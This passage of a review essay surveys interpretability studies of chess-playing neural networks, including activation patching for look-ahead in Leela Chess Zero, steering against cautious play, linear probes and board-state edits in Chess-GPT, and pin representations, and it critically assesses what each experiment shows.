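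The vector might instead track how good the position is for one side. Many of the lines were rejected because the search valued them at least 0.20 lower, and the network computes its value output from these activations. The comparison with random training positions is some evidence against this. A vector that measured only value would select almost any position as a prototype, so its prototypes should not teach a student more than random positions do. But a vector that combined value with some common feature of the board could still pass this test.

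The vector may also depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. This could be one reason why the sparse probe of Lomasov and colleagues, which is based on a similar inequality, lost accuracy in Chess960.

More fundamentally, the activations come from positions that the search had already reached, so they show how the network represents those positions once they arise. If the network itself had a plan, some trace of it should be present in the activations for the position where the sequence starts, and altering that trace should change the moves that follow. Schut and colleagues added vectors for labelled strategic themes to the activations and found that AlphaZero's policy could then solve more puzzles on those themes, which shows that such vectors can affect a move. They report no such test for the newly discovered concepts, and they counted a puzzle as solved based on the first move alone.

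### Contrasting good and bad lines in Leela

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to isolate what a future position adds to the present one. Each input to the sparse autoencoder joins Leela's activations for the starting position with those for a later position in an "optimal" or "suboptimal" line. The lines come from the network's own outputs without a tree search, so "optimal" means only that the network preferred the moves.

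Poupart divided the autoencoder's dictionary into common features *c* and differentiating features *d*, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

Σ |*c*⁺ − *c*⁻| + Σ |*d*⁺ *d*⁻|,

where the plus and minus signs mark the two lines. The first term pushes the common features to take the same values for both lines. The second discourages any differentiating feature from being active for both. Another part of the training rewards the differentiating features for allowing a linear probe to tell the lines apart.

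The "differentiating" features barely separated optimal lines from others. Poupart trained new probes to identify the optimal line and scored them by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and would be about 0.5 for guessing between two equally common classes. The probe scored 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Poupart describes the common features as better for this task, but the reported score is higher for the differentiating features. Each input covered only one square of the board, which makes the task harder, and the low scores do not rule out planning in Leela.

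Some features were tied to one square, such as a1, and others to a single line of play, which Poupart compares to entries in a lookup table. Poupart also presents one feature that seems to concern protecting pieces and another that seems to concern rook threats, and says that these are cherry-picked. Both descriptions refer to arrangements on a board. Poupart did not test whether changing a feature changed Leela's move, so the evidence linking the features to planning comes from how the inputs were paired.

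### Motifs that carry over to new positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) propose a way to detect descriptions that fit only the examples that suggested them. They explain why one move is better than another by finding a motif that is present after the better move and absent after the worse one. Each motif is a short Python function that takes a position and returns true or false.

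Their test has 100 starting positions from master games. In each, the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn, and the alternative loses that advantage. Stockfish 18 continues play after both moves along several branches, stopping at quiet positions with no check or immediate tactic. Positions from the good branches are positives, and those from the bad branches are negatives. "Nearby negatives" follow a good branch until the player loses the advantage with a weaker move near the end. They help identify motifs that merely describe what the good branch looks like. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the ordinary negatives but is also true in a nearby negative.

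A language model is given four positive and four negative positions and writes motifs based on them. Press and Golubev then test each motif on eight new positions of each kind. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so a motif that is true of every position scores 0.

Their method, BinProp, builds a collection of motifs beforehand. A language model proposes one motif at a time, and a program measures how much more often it is true in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones:

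Δ(*f*) = Pr(*f* is true | winning) − Pr(*f* is true | losing).

For example, being ahead in material is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ exceeds one percentage point and it does not overlap too much with a stronger motif. After 100 rounds, BinProp explains a move by choosing motifs that have a high Δ and fit the example positions.

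BinProp raised the average score for all eight language models that Press and Golubev tested. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved most, scoring 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% with BinProp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved least, from 17.3% to 21.4%, and the 95% interval for its gain includes zero. The evidence that feedback between rounds helps is weaker. In shorter runs with a similar amount of computation, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed each motif without feedback, though each condition had only one run.

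A function that answered true or false at random on each position would average about 35%, higher than any of these scores. Real motifs can do worse than chance because the positions in a group are closely related. A motif that gives the wrong answer for one position often does so for all eight, and its score is then zero. The scores are therefore better for comparing motifs than for judging how much any of them explains.

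Those comparisons have some outside support. Sets of ten motifs with higher average scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations (correlation 0.66). Fifteen titled players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses (95% interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the preference could be due to chance.

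BinProp does not use an engine's activations, and Press and Golubev do not claim that its motifs match the engine's internal reasoning. Each motif is a test of a single position, which Stockfish reached 8 to 26 half-moves after the start, rather than a description of a procedure. For example, "The opponent's pieces are tied to passive defence" is a worthwhile goal, but the motif gives no method for achieving it.

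The nearby negatives would still be a useful addition to Schut and colleagues' method. If a vector gave a high score to a line that had just lost its advantage, it would probably be tracking a by-product of the good line. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a vector that measured only value would also score that line low.

### Plans that a player can follow

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) tests something closer to a procedure. A language model receives a small tree of moves, with Stockfish's best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's turns. The model describes the strategy in words, and another language model or a person uses the description to play out a puzzle.

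The test covers more than one line of play. At each of the opponent's turns, the program tries up to three replies, finds the one the player handles worst, and continues from there. Retrograde analysis makes it possible to check a complete strategy in small endings, and this test is a limited version of that check. Because it tries at most three replies, a player can pass the test and still have no answer to a fourth.

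On 100 puzzles, descriptions based on the tree improved play, though usually by less than the tree itself did. A list of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork" or "king safety", typically helped very little. Cui and colleagues conclude that concepts can serve as hints but do not by themselves define a strategy that someone can carry out. Their players were mostly language models that already knew these terms, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain why the themes helped so little.

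Press and Golubev also converted the claims in plans of this kind into Python functions and scored them with their own test. Fable 5's plans scored 2.4%, or 2.8% when it was also given the example positions, compared with 3.1% for its motifs when asked directly. A plan mainly specifies what to do after each reply, which a function that checks a single position cannot express.

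## Testing whether a network looks ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela Chess Zero already holds information about later moves when it chooses the first one, and whether disturbing that information changes the choice. The paper studies the policy output with the tree search switched off, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

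### Squares, puzzles and small changes

Their version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers. Each layer holds a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model holds one for each token. The squares exchange information through 24 attention heads in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might likewise store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

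The test started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and Lichess supplies the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. A "move" here is a half-move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply. In one example, White plays a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4.

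Many puzzles are easy to solve without looking ahead. To remove these, Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, and discarded every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Only 47% of the original puzzles have this pattern.

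Each puzzle also needed a "corrupted" partner, a nearly identical position with a different best move. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece. It kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the puzzle's correct move to below 10% while barely lowering the small network's. If a new pawn attacked the knight's landing square, for example, the small network's probability would fall too, and the program would reject the change.

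### Replacing one square at a time

Activation patching combines the two positions:

1. Run Leela on the corrupted position and store its activations.
2. Run Leela on the original position, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with the stored ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how far the probability of the correct move falls.
4. Repeat for every square and every layer.

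Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In the early layers, the square that the corruption changed has the largest effect, since it is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the first move's target square has the largest effect, because the network computes the move's score from it. Neither result is evidence for or against look-ahead.

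In the middle layers, the third move's target square has an unusually large effect. Patching it at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55. In the example, changing the numbers for h4, where the rook will land two half-moves later, makes Leela less likely to play the knight to g6 now.

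This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot provide, but it shows only that the network's activations on h4 matter. They might represent the rook's future arrival, or just the fact that no Black piece guards the square.

The target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse.

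### From the third move back to the first

Information stored at h4 has to reach g6 to influence the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a far larger average effect than the rest. L12H12 has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

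Jenner and colleagues then set that single weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the later move. In 78 of them, the weights match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, blocking the information that the rook heads carry from its target square should remove what the network computes about the rook's next moves from there. Jenner and colleagues tested this on puzzles that continue after the third move. They left the link to the rook's starting square intact so that the network could still evaluate the third move itself. The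 log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

The effects are generally much weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. For L12H12 the comparison reverses, and the other 4,095 weights matter more than the single one, so the head may be specialised for lines that begin with a sacrifice.

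### A probe in two parts

Jenner and colleagues also tried to read the third move directly. They gave their probe the same form as the calculation inside L12H12. The first part takes the first move's target square, *t*₁, from Leela's policy output and scores every square *y* as a possible target for the third move:

*score*(*y*) = (*U* **h**(*y*)) · (*V* **h**(*t*₁)) + *c*,

where **h**(*y*) is the list of 768 numbers for square *y*, *U* and *V* are matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and *c* is a constant. A standard function (softmax) turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The second part uses the same formula with new matrices to find the square the piece comes from, given the target that the first part chose.

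The probe's accuracy on puzzles held back from training peaked at 92% after layer 12. (The abstract gives this figure for the third move, while the plotted results are for that move's target square.) The same probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time, so the board and the probe's own training account for some of the accuracy, but most of it depends on what Leela learned. The choice of puzzles also raises accuracy, because the third move would be less predictable if the opponent had several good replies.

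Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what algorithm the network uses, and they tested only one line of play in each position. In a forum post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search, which compares several lines. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, choose a safe move without examining where it led. Replying to a comment on the post, Jenner adds that, from informal observation, the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

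### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the experiments on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each digit in a label stands for a square. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, and the third move goes elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves go to different squares. (Cruz gives stricter limits for the puzzle filter than Jenner and colleagues do: 5% for the player's moves and 70% for the reply.)

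L12H12 mattered mainly in puzzles of type 112, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In puzzles of type 123, no single head stood out. Another head, L12H17, carried information back from the third move in some longer lines, especially those without a checkmate.

Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. Patching the seventh move's had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

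A later move by the player had the largest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, and the smallest when the player's move landed on the square the opponent had just reached. This ordering held for the third and fifth moves and partly for the seventh. It is some evidence that the network uses a shared mechanism across depths, since separate mechanisms for each depth would give no reason to expect the same pattern. There are exceptions, including one group of five-move puzzles in which L12H12 carried information from the third move when the pattern predicted the fifth.

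To test whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles and found only 609 positions where it assigns a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves and predicts both continuations with high confidence. Replacing the activations on the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The network therefore holds information about both continuations.

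Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives. But the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves will tend to strengthen the other. The result would look the same if the network assessed each line separately without comparing them. L12H12 is consistent with this, since it seems to carry information back along each line independently.

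### The case for pattern recognition

Cruz admits that these methods cannot show whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The commenter p.b. had raised the same objection under Jenner's post: "I suspect the models learn to recognise multi-move patterns."

According to p.b., the experiments on Leela cannot, even in principle, distinguish look-ahead from learned patterns. Take the knight move to g6. A network might first learn that this move is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. With more training, it learns that the move fails if a Black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the mate, or if a Black knight on g2 guards h4. Its choice then depends on whether h4 is available, so disturbing its information about h4 would spoil the choice even though the network never works through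 the moves. A network that looks ahead would get that information by predicting a move, considering the resulting position, and repeating. The difference, p.b. writes, is "not whether this information is there but how it got there".

Jenner replied that the two lie on a continuous spectrum, from simple patterns to very general algorithms. A network could learn the knight pattern only for those exact squares, or also for their mirror image. More generally, it could learn that the h7 pawn cannot really protect g6, because capturing there would open the h-file to the king. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to the attention heads, which do the same thing in a wide range of positions.

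This did not satisfy p.b., who accepts that a pattern recogniser may contain general parts. If no training game included a piece blocking the mate on h4, a network might have a general circuit for detecting that a bishop can reach h6 but not have learned to connect that fact with the knight move. A network that looked ahead would reach the position after the rook move, find the block and reject the whole line. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. relates this to calculation, the chess players' term for making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position.

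The disagreement is partly about words, but p.b. proposed an experiment that would test whether a network looks ahead. The experimenter would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate, leaving one tactical motif out of the checkmate training but keeping it in the move training. The network would still learn which moves to play. If it looks ahead, it can follow those moves to the end and find the mate, but if it relies on patterns, it should miss the mate because it never learned to connect this motif with one.

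Jenner expected a narrow motif to transfer even without look-ahead, but was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. The two outputs would probably share most of the network's layers, and those layers might already represent something like "the king has no escape". Failure to transfer would therefore be strong evidence against look-ahead, while success would be convincing evidence for it only with a broad motif.

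Another test is to give the network unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes how to make them for language models, by placing pieces at random and using fewer pawns, since pawn structures carry most of the familiar patterns. If a network solved these positions as well as ordinary ones, it would be hard to explain its performance by memorised lines. The evidence so far is mixed. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, a transformer that plays without search follows the rules even in very strange positions but only partly adapts its strategy to variants of chess. In Chess960, it does nearly as well against human players as it does in standard chess, but it falls further behind programs that search.

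Those results concern a different network's play. A more direct test would be to train Jenner and colleagues' probe on ordinary puzzles, apply it to unfamiliar ones that Leela solves, and check whether L12H12 still carries the information. The experiments so far show that Leela uses information tied to the square of a particular later move, and that the same heads carry it in many positions, but not that the network steps through positions one after another.

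### Solutions that the network drops

Even if a network looks ahead, the look-ahead might not decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek investigated this by reading a move choice from every layer of the same Leela network. To read layer 8, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and passed the result to the policy output. They trained nothing new, since a readout trained to reproduce Leela's final answer would tend to hide disagreement between the layers.

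The readouts played sensible chess but were much weaker than the complete network. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, but only to 1082 at layer 10. It then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. The top-ranked move can change several times between layers. In a puzzle that Black solves with a knight sacrifice on g3, the knight move ranks first at layer 6, a losing queen check at layer 9, and a rook move at layer 12. The complete network gives the knight move a probability of 88%.

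In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles. Using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They also required the complete network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. Nearly half end in checkmate.

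With 15 layers, the correct move has many chances to lead by accident. The middle layers also tend to favour checks and captures, and most of these solutions begin with one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. They counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square, and found it in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and again did much worse on an untrained network.

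They also tested whether look-ahead had produced the solution, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights displaced it in 9.8%, and zeroing only the strongest of those displaced it in 5.8%. When they zeroed both the key weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matching control.

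Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. They conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" and that the network computes the solution and then overrides it. The evidence for this conclusion is good in a substantial minority of the puzzles. In the rest, the middle layers may have looked ahead by another route, or may have favoured the right check or capture for a simpler reason.

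### Steering against caution

The network often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it generally favours safe play. They used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to measure which moves each layer favours. Early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

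To test whether this shift causes the network to drop solutions, they steered it. For each term, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the network's preference for that term, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations for all 64 squares:

**h**′ = **h** + *α* · *m* · **v**,

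where **v** is the direction, *m* is the average length of the layer's activations, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* weakens the preference.

The best setting, *α* = −0.5 at layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. They then tested the same setting on the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set, and it recovered 71.7% of the rest.

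A large push to the activations might change the network's moves whatever its direction. As a control, Sandmann and colleagues tried 50 random directions and chose the best strength for each layer in the same way. Three of the four safety-related terms did clearly better than the random directions across the layers, while the fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last few. This comparison used the general puzzles, so it did not measure how many forgotten puzzles a random push would recover.

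Another possibility is that steering just makes the network play more checks and captures, which solve most puzzles of this kind. Terms more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the safety-related terms worked better than their link to checks and captures would predict. Own king safety was again the exception, working only slightly better than predicted.

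Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved, so it must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may likewise have solved some of the 71.7% by making the network bolder in general. The recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that caution contributes to these mistakes, but weaker evidence that each recovered solution was already present in an earlier layer.

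### What the training rewarded

Leela's policy learned to match probabilities based on how often the search visited each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes these visit counts as a noisy proxy for the best move when a network plays without search. A network that drops a solution might therefore be correctly predicting the search's visits, as it was trained to do.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search placed 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and it visited that move most in 99.4% of the puzzles. So the training targets would have favoured the solution, although these positions probably never came up in training. The second-to-last layer was closer to these targets than the final layer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The final layer's bias toward cautious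 moves may work well in most games but fail on these puzzles.

They also ran Leela as a normal engine with its policy taken from either layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which it plays the correct first move.

| Puzzles | Policy taken from | No search (1 position) | 8 positions | 128 positions | 2,048 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
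| | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The final layer scores 0% and 100% without search because of how Sandmann and colleagues chose the puzzles. The rest of the table shows that a modest search recovers most of the forgotten solutions, because the value output rates the position as winning once the search has made the first move. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning at the start of a forgotten puzzle and 75.6% after the correct move. In solved puzzles, the figures are 63.0% and 88.6%.

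A network could represent a winning line and still give a low value because it is likely to play another move, so the low starting figures do not prove that the network has failed to represent the win. The value output largely agrees with the average value of the moves the network might play, weighted by their probabilities. For forgotten puzzles, that average is 23.0%.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran their causal experiments on only one. They cannot explain how that network implements its preference for safety.

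### From forced tactics to endgame technique

The puzzle filter requires a single solution, which excludes much of what makes endgame technique difficult to study. For example, with White's king on e5, a White pawn on e4, Black's king on e8 and White to move, the White king can step to d6, e6 or f6, and all three moves win. The filter would exclude this position.

Some endings have a single winning move. With White's king on f6, the pawn on e5 and Black's king on e8, White must play the king to e6. If Black then goes to d8, White makes progress by going to f7, and if Black goes to f8, White goes to d7, so there is no single third move for a probe to predict. A player who knows the technique has an answer to each reply, whereas the experiments on Leela used lines where one reply was clearly the most likely. Cruz's 609 puzzles do have two branches, but these come from the player's choice of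 first move rather than the opponent's reply.

These king moves are also quiet, and each goes to a different square, so they form a 123 sequence in Cruz's notation. No single head stood out for 123 sequences. The best-documented mechanism, L12H12, responds most strongly to a sacrifice, a capture and a checkmate, and the king-and-pawn ending may go many moves without any of these.

The limit of about seven half-moves need not prevent a network from planning a longer win. A win with king and rook can take sixteen moves by White, but neither a person nor a network has to foresee all of them. In the king-and-pawn ending, a player only needs to see that the king can reach a key square and know that this wins. Such a plan would require only short look-ahead and a structural concept for recognising where to stop. None of these experiments tested for that combination. Leela's strong raw policy played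 this ending almost perfectly in Haque's tests, but it could have done so with or without look-ahead.

Patching would be hard to apply to this ending. Moving Black's king from e8 to e7 in the first position is a small change, but it makes all three winning moves illegal, so a network could respond correctly just by applying the rules. The change would probably affect the small network's output as well. A useful corruption would have to leave the winning moves legal and make them fail only later.

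The layer-by-layer readout would be easier to adapt. A tablebase identifies every move that keeps the win, so a researcher could add up the probabilities of those moves at each layer, even when there is more than one correct line. The totals would show at which layer good endgame moves become likely and whether their probability ever falls in the final layers.

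## Editing one concept and watching the move change

The look-ahead experiments on Leela replaced everything the network had stored on a square. A more selective edit changes one concept and leaves the rest of the activations alone. If the network's moves then change to match the edit, the concept probably plays a part in choosing them. The simplest concept to test this way is the location of a single piece.

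### Deleting a piece from Chess-GPT's board

Chess-GPT reads only move lists such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and learns to predict the next character. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained versions with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million Lichess games. The 16-layer version makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorized games.

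Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to identify whether it was empty and, if not, the type and color of the piece on it. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, which is about one error in every four positions. Probes on an untrained copy of the model still reached 74.7%, probably because many squares are empty or hold the piece that started there.

The probe can also be used to edit the model's activations. For each possible piece on a square, it has a list of 512 weights, which is a direction in those activations. To delete the player's own pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracted a multiple of the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen deleted a piece that the model was about to move and sampled five new moves. With the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the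 altered board, compared with 40.5% without it. The unedited model usually moved the piece that was missing from the altered board.

This comparison is limited because many moves don't involve the deleted piece and are legal on both boards, so an edit that only made the model less likely to move the pawn would also score well. But only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board. At least 6.6% were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen move from d3 to the vacated c2. Those moves are much better evidence that the model was using an altered board. As a side effect, deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct to the probes.

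None of this explains how the model turns a list of moves into a board. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how a similar transformer does this. A move such as "Nf3" gives the square a knight reaches but not the one it leaves, so the model has to work out which knight could have made the move, place it on f3 and clear its old square. Othello, a game in which players turn over each other's discs, offers a partial parallel. According to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, an attention layer in a language model trained on Othello takes something like a weighted average of a square's colour after earlier moves, with the most weight on the move that flipped it. A chess model could carry forward the latest contents of each square in a similar way, but it would need further steps to find the right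 knight.

Karvonen also probed for the skill of the players, which appears nowhere on the board. The probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model. The training text contained no ratings, but an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the model's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong ones. From the normal starting position, adding this vector raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the model treats random moves as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match.

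The skill vector therefore seems to bring out ability the model already has. It does not show what knowledge that ability depends on, because better tactics, better endgame technique and fewer oversights would all raise the win rate.

### What "88% success" measures

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the deletion test on a much larger scale. They trained a 12-layer language model on 94 million games, with each move written as a pair of squares such as "e2e4". They report that edits made with ordinary linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits made through the features of a sparse autoencoder.

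Neither figure is the share of edits that succeeded. Davis and colleagues measured "legal move probability mass",

*P*(*B*) = Σ *y*ᵥ, summed over every token *v* that could form part of a legal move on board *B*,

where *y*ᵥ is the probability that the model gives to *v* as its next token. They averaged this over all the edits, taking *B* to be the board with the piece removed.

The unedited model scores 41.0% on that altered board because its most probable move, which gets about 60% of the probability on average, becomes illegal when the piece is deleted. Sparse-feature edits score 41%, about the same as no edit. With more than 400,000 edits, the researchers could detect a slight improvement statistically, but they call it too small to change the model's behaviour meaningfully. Probe edits score 88.8%, about four-fifths of the way from 41.0% to the 99.7% that the unedited model scores on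 the real board.

As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The model's first choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits, so the size of the edits cannot explain the result. They also added the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. This disrupted the model, which scored 62.0% on the later board and 55.0% on the real one.

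The measure shares the weakness of Karvonen's legality test. The score would be close to 100% even if an edit left the model's board unchanged and only moved probability from the model's top square to its other choices. A single worked example is more convincing. After 1.e4 d5, the model gives 75.8% to capturing on d5 with the e4 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited only the Black pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5. This blocks White's e4 pawn and leaves it nothing to capture. After the edit, the e4 pawn's probability was negligible and the d2 pawn's was 76%. The edit didn't change the e4 pawn, so the model must have combined the new locations of the Black pawns with how pawns move.

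An edit like this would be of little use if the activations depended heavily on move order. Davis and colleagues therefore compared games that reached the same position through different sequences of moves. At every layer, the activations for the same position were more alike than those for unrelated positions, and this gap in similarity grew greatly with depth. The model occasionally made illegal moves, mostly just after a pawn had promoted. Promotion happens in only about a third of games, so a model trained on ordinary games may track the board least reliably in the endings where technique matters most.

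The layer where probes are most accurate is not necessarily the best layer to edit. Probes decode the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but the preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports that edits worked best at earlier layers. By layers 7 and 8, the model may already have used the board state to choose a move.

### Pins and a placebo

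Deleting a piece changes a fact about one square, whereas a pin depends on several. With White's king on e1, a White knight on e2, a Black rook on e8 and nothing else on the file, the knight is pinned to the king and may not move, which is called an absolute pin. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) examines whether the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues represents such pins, and whether it uses them.

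A linear probe on the trained network identified pins far better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained copy of the network or with random labels. Its accuracy therefore can't be explained by the locations of the pieces alone, the network's size alone or an ability to fit any labels. Training made it possible to read pins from the network, but these results don't show whether the network uses that information.

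To test that, the study took the difference between the average activations for positions with and without a pin, and moved the network's activations along this direction. The transformer divides the possible chances of winning into bands and gives each band a probability. The edit often changed which band was most probable, which looks like evidence that pins influence the evaluation.

The study then made an edit of equal size along a "placebo" direction, which represents the broader concept of an enemy rook, bishop or queen standing in line with the king. Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, but the alignment can also occur without a pin. If White also has a pawn on e3 in the example above, the rook and king are still in line, but neither the pawn nor the knight is pinned. The placebo edit changed the value output more than the pin edit did. The two directions are nearly at right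 angles, so the placebo edit made little change along the pin direction.

Given the placebo result, the change in evaluation after editing the pin direction does not show that the evaluation depends on pins in particular. The network might respond to many changes in what it represents around the king. A random direction is too weak a control to expose this problem, because most random directions have little to do with anything the later layers use. If editing the pin direction has a larger effect than editing a random one, that shows only that the pin direction is not noise. The placebo result also does not prove that the network ignores pins, since it might use both pins and the placebo concept.

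A further check scored every available move after the edit, and the recommended move rarely changed. If the edit lowers the predicted chance of winning from 60% to 50% for one move and from 55% to 45% for another, both predictions may fall into new bands, but the first move is still better. A changed evaluation therefore does not show that the network would choose a different move. The program that plays the transformer's moves considers only legal ones, so the network does not need to recognise a pin to avoid moving its own pinned piece. This may also be a simpler reason why the recommended move rarely changed.

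The best layer for reading pins also differed from the best layer for editing them, in both the 270-million-parameter transformer and a 9-million-parameter version. A researcher who edits only where the probe is most accurate could miss the strongest effect.

### The knight-fork head

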